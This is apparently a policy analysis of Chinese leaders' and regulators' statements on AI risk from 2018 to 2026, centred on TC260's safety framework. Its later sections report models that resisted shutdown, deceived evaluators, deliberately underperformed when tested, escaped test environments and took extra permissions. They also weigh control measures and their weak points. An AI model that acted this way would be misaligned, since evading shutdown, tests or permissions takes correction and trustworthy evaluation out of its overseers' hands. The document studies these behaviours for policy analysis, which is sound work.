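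Most of what Xi said was about catching up. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he wanted China to win "superiority" in AI through breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and foundational software. He also listed ways to do this, including patents, taxes, government procurement and AI lessons at every stage of schooling.

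In one paragraph of his remarks to a Politburo study session, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". In the bilingual text of CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, the Chinese word describing the risks differs slightly from the one describing the opportunities and means that nobody has *encountered* them before. Xi then called for faster work on laws and ethical standards and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He ended with the 2018 formula that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

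Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. He expected new regulation soon and thought the session made the two-month-old China AI Safety and Development Association look more influential.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI also saw more concern in the new language. They noted that documents at this level usually include a sentence or two on safety, while this one had a whole paragraph. But they found similar warning and response mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. They concluded that Xi had given China's existing position more emphasis but had not changed its direction.

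Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little was new. The readout contains nothing about generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. She saw the choice of lecturer as another sign of indifference to these developments, because Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University works on computer vision and pattern recognition.

Singer and Concordia compared Xi's words with his earlier statements and found them stronger, while Toner compared them with the changes in the technology since 2018 and found that they had barely kept up. Her point about AGI is stronger than it looks, because the drafters left out a term for general AI that the Politburo had used two years before.

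Her inference from the lecturer is weaker, because Zheng, given his interests, may well have talked to the Politburo about more than cameras. He has called AI a double-edged sword and noted that technology has caused disasters for humanity, according to ChinaTalk. As recently as 2021, he listed giving machines self-awareness and emotions among the three great challenges of his field.

The silence also doesn't prove that nobody raised extreme risks. Chinese security experts and standards bodies were already discussing them, so Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that they were on the agenda. Another contributor, the independent researcher Kristy Loke, offered a simpler explanation. She read the session as confirming that China hopes to win by spreading AI through its economy instead of racing to AGI. Leaders who aren't pursuing AGI have less reason to discuss it, whether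 or not they fear it.

Singer also relied on the phrase "global public good", which he thought Xi had borrowed from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Venice in 2024. That would mean ideas from the international safety movement had reached Xi. ChinaTalk's contributor thought some influence was plausible but noticed a difference in meaning. Xue Lan and the other scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, because every country gains when any one country prevents an accident. Xi may have borrowed their phrase, but he applied it to AI itself and was talking about sharing its benefits with developing countries, not about safety.

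Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought China's leaders probably saw an existential threat in AI, but he meant the threat that China would fall behind while the United States cut off its access to the technology.

### When the subject is something else

A reader who looks only at sessions and speeches about AI will overestimate how often Xi brings up its dangers. On 10 December 2025 he addressed the Party's annual conference on the economy. The official summary of *Key Tasks of Current Economic Work*, an article containing part of his speech, has one short sentence on AI: officials should extend "AI Plus", the programme for putting AI to use across the economy, and improve AI governance. Less than two weeks earlier, the Politburo had held a session on controlling the internet. The American translators of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025)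 concluded that Xi seemed to view AI more as a help than a threat to the Party's control of online speech.

Chinese scholars who study Xi's statements had not found much about catastrophe in them either. Yang Xiujun's *The Formative Logic, Core Tenets and Practical Strategy of Xi Jinping's Important Statements on AI* (2024) sorts them under strategic opportunity, empowerment through technology, ethical norms and people's livelihoods. Yang, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, credits Xi with a deep "sense of worry", but this is a standard compliment for a Chinese leader. As an admirer, Yang had reason to make Xi look far-sighted, and would presumably have given extreme risk a heading if Xi had said much about it by then.

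### The missing words of January 2026

The Politburo met again on 30 January 2026 to study "future industries". The lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank whose researchers had given loss of control "medium-low priority" two months earlier.

Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's forum on the July speech that Xi had already "sounded the alarm" about loss of control at this January session. The official summary does not support this. In the translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks".

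The full speech shows that Arcesati was right. The Party journal Qiushi printed it on 1 June 2026, according to *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026). In the fifth and last point of the Chinese text, Xi tells the Politburo to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to prepare for "new types of risk". His examples are 技术失控 (technology going out of control), breaches of ethics and misuse of data. The January summary had only the words "related risks" in place of the warning systems and all three examples.

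They probably did not single out this passage. The summary is less than half as long as the speech, and they shortened the points about industry as well. Risk takes up about a twentieth of each version. Still, for four months, anyone relying on the summary would have thought that Xi had told the Politburo nothing specific about the dangers of new technology. The vague readouts of 2018 and 2023 may have left out similar examples, but no fuller texts are available to check.

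The January speech also weakens one cynical explanation of what Xi said in July. If "loss of control" had first appeared before an audience of foreign delegations, his speechwriters might have chosen it simply to please them. In fact he had used the idea six months earlier, in a closed room, with the people who run the country. (Editors can revise a speech before printing it, so the words may be a little younger than January. Even then, they reached Party officials before they reached foreigners.)

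There are two reasons to be careful with it, though. Xi said that *technology* might go out of control, and the technologies he had listed for the coming five years included quantum computing, nuclear fusion, biomanufacturing and brain–computer interfaces. AI appeared on that list mainly as "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. His warning could apply to an engineered microbe escaping from a factory as well as to a rogue AI.

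The other reason is the purpose he gave officials for handling these risks, which was to create a good environment for innovation and industry. In the same speech, translated as Xi (2026), *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, he demanded "extraordinary measures" to obtain technologies that foreigners could withhold. He wanted officials to "explore" scientific and effective ways to regulate.

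### The speech to scientists, 8 July 2026

Xi's next major statement came at an event that combined China's science prize ceremony with meetings of its two national academies and its association for science and technology. Most of his six points were about routine research matters, such as funding, talent, prizes and wasted grant money. He was proud that spending on research and development had reached 2.8 per cent of the economy in 2025, above the OECD average for the first time. He wanted major national projects in frontier fields, including AI.

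His sixth point was about ethics and security. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were spreading faster and faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "increasingly apparent" (translation by Tracking People's Daily, *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*). He asked for clearer ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, better assessment of security risks, and stronger protection for critical facilities. He ended by calling for China to increase its influence over international rules.

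Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described the change in tone as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". This is a fair description of the change since 2018, because "potential" risks may never materialise, whereas an effect that is increasingly apparent has already begun. But the metaphor covers AI's benefits as much as its harms, and Xi didn't tell the scientists what had gone wrong. He might have meant fraud with faked videos, job losses or cyberattacks.

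He also did not mention loss of control, although he was speaking to the people in China best able to do something about it. Instead, he expressed the older wish for technology that is "safe and controllable". So he did not yet use the phrase "loss of control" every time he spoke about AI.

### The Qiushi essay

A week later, two days before the World AI Conference opened, Qiushi posted *Let Technology Forever Be a Tool of Humans* (2026), an essay that elaborated on this sixth point. It appeared under Wen Ping, a pen name for commentary, so it is an approved text but not one by Xi.

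Wen Ping's main fear is that people will give up their own judgement. They may accept whatever an algorithm recommends, describe their lives in terms of "parameters" and "user profiles", and become data points in somebody else's system. The essay draws on Marx's view that machines extend human powers and on Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a utensil. Its remedies are laws, ethics reviews, accountability for companies and public education about AI. It does not discuss models that deceive their makers or resist being shut down.

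Arcesati inferred that the Party may be leaning towards a broader idea of human control, including human judgement and power, whereas Western debates focus on superintelligence. But the two concerns overlap. Wen Ping's "deeper danger" is that AI comes to decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge the decisions. If that became permanent everywhere, humans would have lost control lastingly, which is a catastrophe by the usual definition, even without any AI turning against people. Wen Ping, however, treats it as a problem that good regulation can manage, and tells readers to welcome AI "with open arms".

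One sentence in the essay closely resembles a sentence in Xi's speech two days later. Wen Ping wrote that the more powerful the technology becomes, the more promptly rules must keep up. Xi used the same Chinese construction, and the same words for "must" and "promptly", when he spoke about measures against loss of control. The drafters may have worked from the same guidance. If so, Xi's "loss of control" might cover the loss of the broad human mastery described in Wen Ping's essay as well as an engineer's loss of command over a particular system.

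### The Shanghai keynote, 17 July 2026

This was the first time Xi had attended the World AI Conference in person. The presidents and prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand were there, with the secretary-general of the United Nations and delegates from more than 100 countries and international organisations.

Xi put risk second among his four recommendations, after innovation and ahead of cultural diversity and global governance. He asked for AI to remain "a trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control", and for the warning and response systems he had wanted since 2025. Later he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability". He spoke of forestalling loss of control almost at the end, in his closing appeal. In the recommendation on risk itself, the threats he named were "abuses and malicious use", which are things people do with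 AI.

The conference also issued a fifteen-point chair's statement, which the People's Daily printed beside the speech. The statement is more specific than Xi's speech about some dangers. The chair warned that frontier AI threatens the computer networks behind finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asked the world's leading AI companies to develop it prudently and with the necessary guardrails. The chair also called for limits on what AI agents may decide by themselves. The statement includes Xi's demand that AI stay under human control, but not the phrase "loss of control", so its drafters probably did not consider that phrase central to the speech.

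Xiaomeng Lu, one of the specialists in DigiChina's forum, thought the position of the risk passage was notable in itself, because leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks or mentioned it only briefly. She suggested that officials could treat the dangers of the most capable models as distant while Chinese models lagged, but that those dangers were closer now that Chinese developers were approaching the frontier. She added that China also had more to gain from showing foreign customers that it shared their concerns.

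Lu's observation holds for the Shanghai speech, which Xi gave to an international audience. But she also cited his 8 July speech as part of the shift, and in that speech, given to a domestic audience nine days earlier, he still put safety last. This difference favours her less flattering explanation, that the government wants to look responsible abroad. The main evidence against that explanation is the January session, where Xi, with no foreigners present, spoke of technology going out of control.

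Xi encouraged open-source AI in his first recommendation. Some observers had expected China to retreat from it, partly because models that anyone can download become more dangerous as they become more capable. Kendra Schaefer saw a commercial and political reason for Xi's unwillingness to give up open source, since cheap Chinese models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology. But she also expected tighter limits on what developers may publish.

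Xi's encouragement of open-source AI helps show how he ranks the risk. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. A leader who thought the next generation of models might help terrorists make a biological weapon, or might escape human control, would have a strong reason to keep those models closed. Xi's encouragement suggests that he doesn't expect such dangers soon or that he cares more about the influence open models bring. Arcesati noted press reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of its open models, but she could not tell whether officials were worried about the models' behaviour or about giving away know-how.

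### What changed and what stayed the same

| Occasion | Audience | Wording on risk | Place and rough share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study session, 31 October 2018 | Politburo | "potential risks"; "secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | End of the last paragraph; 7% |
| National Security Commission, 30 May 2023 | Security leadership | "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence" | One clause |
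| Study session, 25 April 2025 | Politburo | "unprecedented risks and challenges" (前所未遇风险挑战) | Fifth of six paragraphs; 13% |
| Study session, 30 January 2026 | Politburo | technology going out of control (技术失控) | Last of five points; 5% |
| Science conference, 8 July 2026 | Scientists and engineers | "double-edged sword" effect (双刃剑) | Last of six points; under 10% |
| World AI Conference, 17 July 2026 | Foreign leaders, officials, companies | "forestall loss of control" (防范失控); "always under human control" | Second of four points, and two later passages; 13% |

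The percentages are rough, based on counts of Chinese characters (English words for 2018). The figures for January and 8 July cover technology in general, and summaries may not keep the proportions of what Xi said. Even so, between April 2025 and July 2026 his language about AI became much more pointed, while the share of his remarks about its risks stayed at about an eighth.

Xi's wording became more severe. He described the risks as "potential" in 2018, "unprecedented" in 2025 and "increasingly apparent" in 2026. He also became more specific about what might go wrong. In the two earlier study sessions he asked for AI that was "controllable", a word with several meanings in Chinese policy. In 2026 he spoke of loss of control and said that humans must keep control, which excludes some of those meanings.

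Much of the change in tone may reflect the change in AI. The systems of 2018 could recognise faces and play board games, and by July 2026 agents could work alone for hours. Xi could have had the same attitude to risk throughout and still have chosen stronger words. Ranking safety higher or accepting slower progress for its sake would be clearer evidence of a change in attitude, and he does neither in these texts. Nearly all the subjects that Toner listed as missing were also still missing. Xi's Shanghai speech does not mention large models, agents, AGI or superintelligence, although the chair's statement covers two of them.

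Xi used exactly the same phrase, "safe, reliable and controllable", in 2018, 2025 and the Shanghai speech. Since 2025 he has also repeatedly called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in nearly the same words. This repetition is mildly encouraging because lower officials are unlikely to mistake it for a passing remark. But over fifteen months of asking for these systems, he did not publicly announce that they worked.

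Xi has been just as consistently more specific about growth than about risk. In 2018 he listed the industries that AI should transform, and in 2025 he listed the policy tools that officials should use to support it. In Shanghai he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. When he asked for measures against loss of control, he gave no deadline or budget and did not say who would be responsible for them.

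## The cyberspace regulator's risk frameworks

In Shanghai, Xi asked for measures against loss of control but did not explain how AI might get out of control. Two months later, on 14 September 2026, TC260, a committee far below him, offered several explanations in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists dangers and proposes remedies. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025, so readers can compare how the committee's descriptions of the same dangers changed.

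### Who writes the framework and what force it has

The CAC, the internet regulator, guides the drafting. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes TC260 as the CAC's link to industry experts. TC260 issued version 2.0 with the national computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba, Huawei, universities and leading research labs in that version's acknowledgements. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters. A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies.

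A danger that reaches the final text has therefore passed review by both AI developers and regulators, so it is unlikely to be only one official's concern. But companies that help with the drafting can also argue against expensive duties. Because describing a risk costs them nothing, they have much less reason to oppose even a vivid description.

The framework is not legally binding. CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) asked Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, how companies would come to act on it. Wen said that regulators can use it as a yardstick for assessing companies, and that customers will trust companies that follow it. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that its users cannot stop. Nobody could fine the company for ignoring the framework, but an official reviewing the agent under a binding rule could ask why it lacks a safeguard that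 the regulator's own experts recommend.

TC260 also turns parts of the framework into standards. Four months after version 1.0, it drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The labelling standards show that TC260 follows up its proposals, but not that it follows up those on the gravest risks, since labels on synthetic videos do little to prevent a catastrophe. A 90-page TC260 report on AI agents comes closer to addressing such risks. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report deals mostly with data leaks, misuse of tools and similar everyday failures, though it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for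 people to intervene. China has since begun drafting a mandatory standard for agents.

According to Geopolitechs, publishing a new version every year keeps the CAC influential. That gives the agency an incentive to find new risks, which is a reason to discount the list's growing length slightly.

The framework also has foreign readers. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 said that version 1.0 was meant to build consensus among governments and to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal of October 2023. All three versions have an official English text, but Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic use. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings that followed, where Chinese diplomats presented a different initiative.

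TC260 released version 3.0 at the cybersecurity week as well, but this time diplomats used it immediately. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited it the next day when asked about American warnings on AI. Xi was due in Washington later that month. The preface and the principles would be the natural place to address foreigners, so the technical clauses further in are safer evidence of what the drafters think.

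### How the loss-of-control scenario changed

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI might do | Obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power | Make a sudden "leap" in intelligence, then obtain resources, copy itself and seek power | Improve itself ever faster; deceive evaluators, refuse instructions, attack other systems |
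| How the drafters present it | A future possibility that nobody can rule out | A possibility, with prevention now a governing principle | Partly a matter of reported cases |
| Some of the remedies | Tasks for everyone from developers to ordinary internet users | Circuit breakers; a human final decision; no weapons data in training | Identities and narrow permissions for agents; human approval of risky actions; safety checks during training |

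The 2024 framework's scenario was already extreme: future AI might end up competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. The 2025 version added the leap in intelligence. This makes the scenario more worrying for a regulator, because a sudden improvement leaves no time to write rules.

By 2026 the framework could draw on reports of what models had done, and it also explained the cause differently. The 2024 version had listed self-awareness among the steps towards a contest between AI and humanity. In version 3.0, the main clause on misbehaviour says that models break rules "in order to complete a task or goal" (为完成任务或者目标). Many alignment researchers explain the danger in the same way, since a system without consciousness or ill will can still break rules that stand in the way of its goal.

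Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of *shikong* for AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a machine no longer working according to rules or human wishes and humans losing command of it. The 2024 and 2025 scenarios were about humans losing command, while Version 3.0 covers both.

### Weapons knowledge and the remedies

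Version 1.0 of TC260's framework warned that AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 went further and warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It raised the concern that terrorists could acquire such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. "Loss of control" here refers to weapons knowledge, so it would be a mistake to count this mention as evidence of worry about rogue AI.

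Their remedy was to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. That should help against a model that has memorised dangerous material, but it does little about the route they had just described, in which a model looks up documents that were not in its training data. They were also vague about models that anyone can download. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, but they find its proposed response, assessing how flaws spread from one model to others, unsatisfying.

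In version 3.0, TC260 calls for shared norms on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) in general. OhmyNews reports that the document covers all the disasters that worry Americans, which would include weapons, and adds many dangers missing from American lists. On 10 September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", which suggests that the regulator had biology in mind that month.

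To guard against loss of control, version 2.0 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations", as well as human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. Such a switch works only if the AI does not block it. A year later, the committee that drafted it reported that models had disabled their shutdown mechanisms, which casts doubt on this remedy.

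The appendix on agents in version 3.0 relies less on obedience. OhmyNews compares it to personnel management. The operator gives each agent an identity and only the permissions its job requires, and a person must approve dangerous operations. When the operator retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and clears any processes left running. A misbehaving agent can do only as much damage as its permissions allow, provided it cannot obtain more. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 warns that models may obtain additional permissions.

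Outside supervision is weaker. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says TC260 asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe. If a developer's checks missed a model that hides its abilities, outsiders might have no way to notice.

### Version 3.0 in Chinese

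The preface's paragraph on new risks begins with cyberattacks and the spread of digital dangers into the physical world. It ends with recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI that then helps to build still better AI. Looking "further ahead" (更深远地看), the preface says that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

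The sentence presents the acceleration as a fact and the loss of control as an open question, because *huifou* (会否) means "will it or won't it". The word for control, *zhangkong* (掌控), suggests having something in one's grasp. Humans might lose control of the course of the technology as a whole, not just of one faulty system. That is a large worry, and few governments have put it in an official document so plainly. But the sentence only directs officials to watch this development, not to prevent it or slow it down.

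Principle 1.5 has a stronger verb in its title, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). Under that title, TC260 first asks for better prevention of "prominent risks such as loss of control over agents' behaviour". This example concerns software agents that exist today, so it is narrower than the title, which on its own might suggest a rule about superintelligence. The text then turns to international consensus, warning systems, emergency response and keeping AI under human control.

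The frankest passage is a technical clause headed "behaviour deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期). It is fourth in the list of model safety risks, after invented facts, unreliable safeguards and attacks through malicious instructions. TC260 writes that a model may take system privileges and outside resources without permission and get around security protections. It may also actively deceive its evaluators, conceal its real abilities and refuse users' instructions.

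A box beside the clause gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to stop, and interfered with the shutdown mechanism. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments to raise their scores and entered real systems. The framework concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges to human control of AI, to people's ability to interrupt it and to the validity of safety tests.

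The last of these matters for the rest of the framework because a regulator learns less from a passed test if the model can recognise the test and behave differently during it. China's approach relies heavily on tests and standards, so TC260 was admitting a weakness in its own method.

The box is limited evidence of Chinese concern. It cites "relevant reports from the industry" (业界相关报道), names no company and describes no original experiments. It refers to "individual models" (个别模型), which makes the cases sound exceptional. Some of the behaviour closely resembles the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a Chinese reader could take the box as a warning about American products. But the clause does not distinguish between American and Chinese models, and Chinese models have done similar things. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the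 restrictions of a British government test environment.

A neighbouring clause attributes unreliable safeguards to insufficient "safety alignment" (安全对齐) during training, which leaves a model unable to absorb safety rules. Arcesati doubted that Xi's July speech showed concern about alignment. She may be right about Xi, but this clause, written by specialists, clearly shows that concern.

The same clause also has a political side. It criticises closed models, the kind the leading American companies sell, because outsiders cannot audit their rules. But it concedes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Xi had encouraged open-source AI only two months earlier, which made it unlikely that the framework would recommend giving up open models, and it did not.

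### Innovation and American chips

In one sentence, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), gives development and security equal weight (并重), and makes preventing AI risks "the starting point and the end point" (出发点和落脚点). No one could follow all three literally. If a safety test would delay a new model by six months, putting innovation first favours releasing the model, starting from risk prevention favours the test, and giving development and security equal weight doesn't settle the choice.

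Principle 1.1 calls for tolerance towards AI research and for "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies may make mistakes and correct them. But it also tells officials to act promptly when a risk endangers people's rights, the public interest, national security or "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). This suggests that officials should be lenient about ordinary faults but firm about severe ones, which is a sensible way to combine the two aims. It leaves open how much innovation they should give up when a danger is severe but uncertain, as most catastrophic AI risks are.

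In the next principle, TC260 says that preventing risks in time will better support innovation. That is often true, since a disaster could turn the public against AI. But this argument gives only weak support to measures that protect people while making AI less capable or delaying it.

The framework defines AI safety broadly. The chapter with the clause on deceptive models also has an entry on foreign export controls. It calls the risk of losing foreign chips and software "prominent" (突出), the same adjective it applies to loss of control over agents. But it says only that models "may" break rules, while it describes certain countries' use of export controls to obstruct China as already happening.

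OhmyNews argues from this that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping from humans, while China sees it as technology escaping from the order of state and society, with American controls as one of the causes. This overstates the contrast, since American officials also worry about Chinese technology and TC260 discusses escape from humans at length. But OhmyNews is right that an official can invoke this framework to request money for domestic chips as easily as for research on deceptive models. An outsider can therefore infer little from the document's name about what its supporters want from it.

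These concerns can also lead to opposite policies. TC260 warns that AI makes cyberattacks easier and that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of security between countries. A government worried about the attacks might restrain the most capable models, while one more worried about the imbalance will want to build its own as fast as possible.

### Interpretations on the regulator's website

Chinese regulators often publish experts' commentaries to explain a new document. After version 2.0 came out, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the "long-term survival of humanity", according to China Daily, a state newspaper. Wang thought the core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. The Straits Times describes a commentary on the same site,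 perhaps Wang's, that explained the new principle on loss of control as a defence against threats to human survival and development. The commentary also discussed a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

Another commentator, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. He wrote that it had brought existential risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, into policy considerations.

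Commentators of this kind are expected to praise the document, so Wang's description of the change as a "major leap" is weak evidence of its importance. Their choice of subject is more informative, because they could have written only about jobs, data protection or false information, and nobody required them to mention human survival. Wang was also well placed to know what the drafters intended, since the head of the same laboratory chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. And the CAC, which censors the internet, published Wang's article on its own site.

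Still, an expert's explanation of a principle should be distinguished from the principle itself. Wen Yuheng, discussing version 3.0 in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), stressed that agents' actions now have effects in the real world, and said nothing about survival. Both experts were explaining official texts to the public, but readers who saw only one explanation would get quite a different impression of what worries the regulator from those who saw only the other.

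Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments, get around safety limits and attack real production systems. This warning carries more authority than an academic's commentary because it came from inside the regulator, and it is more specific than anything Xi had said in public. But Wang was describing something close to that summer's incidents, so the remark shows that the CAC pays attention to events but not that it expects anything worse.

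### Who influenced whom

Besides the clause that TC260 copied from Xi's July speech, version 3.0 echoes the speech in smaller ways. The preface presents the work as a search for the correct answers to AI's four "questions of the times", evidently the four questions with which Xi opened. Version 3.0 also adopts his aim of ensuring that AI is "safe and controllable".

The copied clause appears in principle 1.5, whose title TC260 had adopted in 2025, even before Xi's closed January session. The simplest explanation is that the idea passed from the experts to Xi and then back to them with his authority.

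Another possible explanation is that the phrase came from the CAC in both texts, since CAC officials guide the framework and may also contribute material to the leaders' speeches on AI. In that case, Xi and his speechwriters need not have read TC260's work. Either way, people below the top leadership used the phrase first, which counts against the idea that Chinese officials discuss loss of control only because Xi told them to.

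The parts of version 3.0 with no counterpart in Xi's speech are the best evidence of what the specialists themselves believe, because an official who only wanted to show loyalty could have just quoted him. Xi said that safeguards must come more promptly as technology advances faster. TC260 added that technology might advance faster because AI improves itself. Version 3.0 also covers deceptive models, refused instructions and agents, which Xi did not mention.

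### From the committee to the Politburo

A standards committee's document can show outsiders what Xi and his colleagues tolerate, though not what Xi himself thinks. Officials at the CAC, which also serves Xi's own commission on cyberspace, twice let the drafters expand the discussion of AI escaping human control. If the top leaders regarded such talk as foreign nonsense, those officials would have had good reason to remove it by the second version.

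On the day version 3.0 appeared, a China Daily editorial dismissed calls by American AI executives to moderate development as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as CNA reported. The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering the same day. Officials could easily have dropped the sentence on self-improvement to avoid sounding like those executives, but they kept it. Chinese officials therefore seem free to describe the danger as long as they do not endorse an American plan to slow down.

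It is much harder to learn from such a text how the leaders rank the danger. Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks. TC260 grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. These grades help an official decide how carefully to treat a particular product, but not whether the country should spend more on chips or on research on controlling AI. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged the Party's priorities from its conduct. They noted that control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules, and that the country gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice. TC260's "first priority" a year later gives little reason to revise that judgment.

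Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said in Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Chinese policymakers tend to treat AI as powerful but governable. Version 3.0 fits this description. It describes cases of models evading control and responds with permissions, approvals, standards and emergency plans. Its principles do not cover what to do if those measures prove inadequate, for example whether developers should stop training a model that nobody can reliably test.

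A Politburo that feared a catastrophe would want specialists to do this work, but one that cared mainly about growth might allow it too, because guidance is easy to issue and useful in talks with foreigners. The framework is therefore only modest evidence that the leaders are concerned, and much stronger evidence that the specialists are. But the arguments about deceptive and self-improving AI now appear in a document that the regulator under Xi's own commission supervised, so if the leaders fail to act on them, ignorance is no longer a very plausible explanation.

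## Plans, binding rules and money

Companies can ignore TC260's framework, but a binding rule can keep a product off the market. Plans are also harder for a government to issue lightly, because officials use them to decide where to put their time and budgets. If China's leaders rank catastrophic AI risk highly, some of that concern should show up in what they require and fund.

### AI in the national emergency plan

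In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which sets out who takes charge in a flood, an epidemic or a terrorist attack. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites the plan as evidence that China groups AI incidents with natural disasters and that the authorities are considering catastrophes worse than ordinary software failures.

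The Chinese text of the plan supports a weaker claim. "AI safety" (人工智能安全) appears once in 19 pages, as the last of 22 things officials should monitor, after animal diseases, data security and unusual financial movements. The section that defines emergencies lists nuclear accidents and cybersecurity incidents but no AI incident.

That omission may not matter much. The CAC coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents, so it would presumably handle an AI agent that attacked a power grid, while the health commission would handle an engineered virus. The organisation where an emergency starts must contain it and report it truthfully. The drafters also told officials to raise the level of response decisively for unlikely but very dangerous extreme events. That instruction would suit an AI catastrophe well, though they wrote it for disasters of every kind.

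The plan contains no measures specific to AI, such as rules on who may order a laboratory to shut down a model or how to find copies of it. TC260 came closer in September 2025 with an emergency guide for generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories, such as content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guide does not explicitly cover the dangers of the most advanced models, but Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, noted that the guide's reporting channels could eventually be used for those too. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former industry minister, was still calling for an AI emergency mechanism across several departments, with regular drills, so he presumably did not think China already had an adequate one.

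How the leaders classify AI is more interesting than the plan itself. Concordia AI reported that three days after the plan's release, Xi held a Politburo session on public safety that grouped AI with disaster prevention, industrial accidents, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. The Central Committee had used a similar grouping in a July 2024 decision. Sheehan inferred that the committee meant large-scale threats to the public rather than what chatbots say, because it dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere in the decision. So the leaders have put AI in a category meant for mass harm, though doing so required very little of them.

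### The Five-Year Plan and the adoption targets

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, covers 2026 to 2030 and influences budgets and officials' incentives throughout the government. It mentions AI 30 times. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) describes the plan's safety passages as surprisingly detailed for a document about economic and social development. The drafters asked for risk management throughout AI's life cycle, security assessments, and the monitoring, warning and response systems that Xi had requested in April 2025. But the only dangers they named were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". They also wrote repeatedly about AI's effect on jobs.

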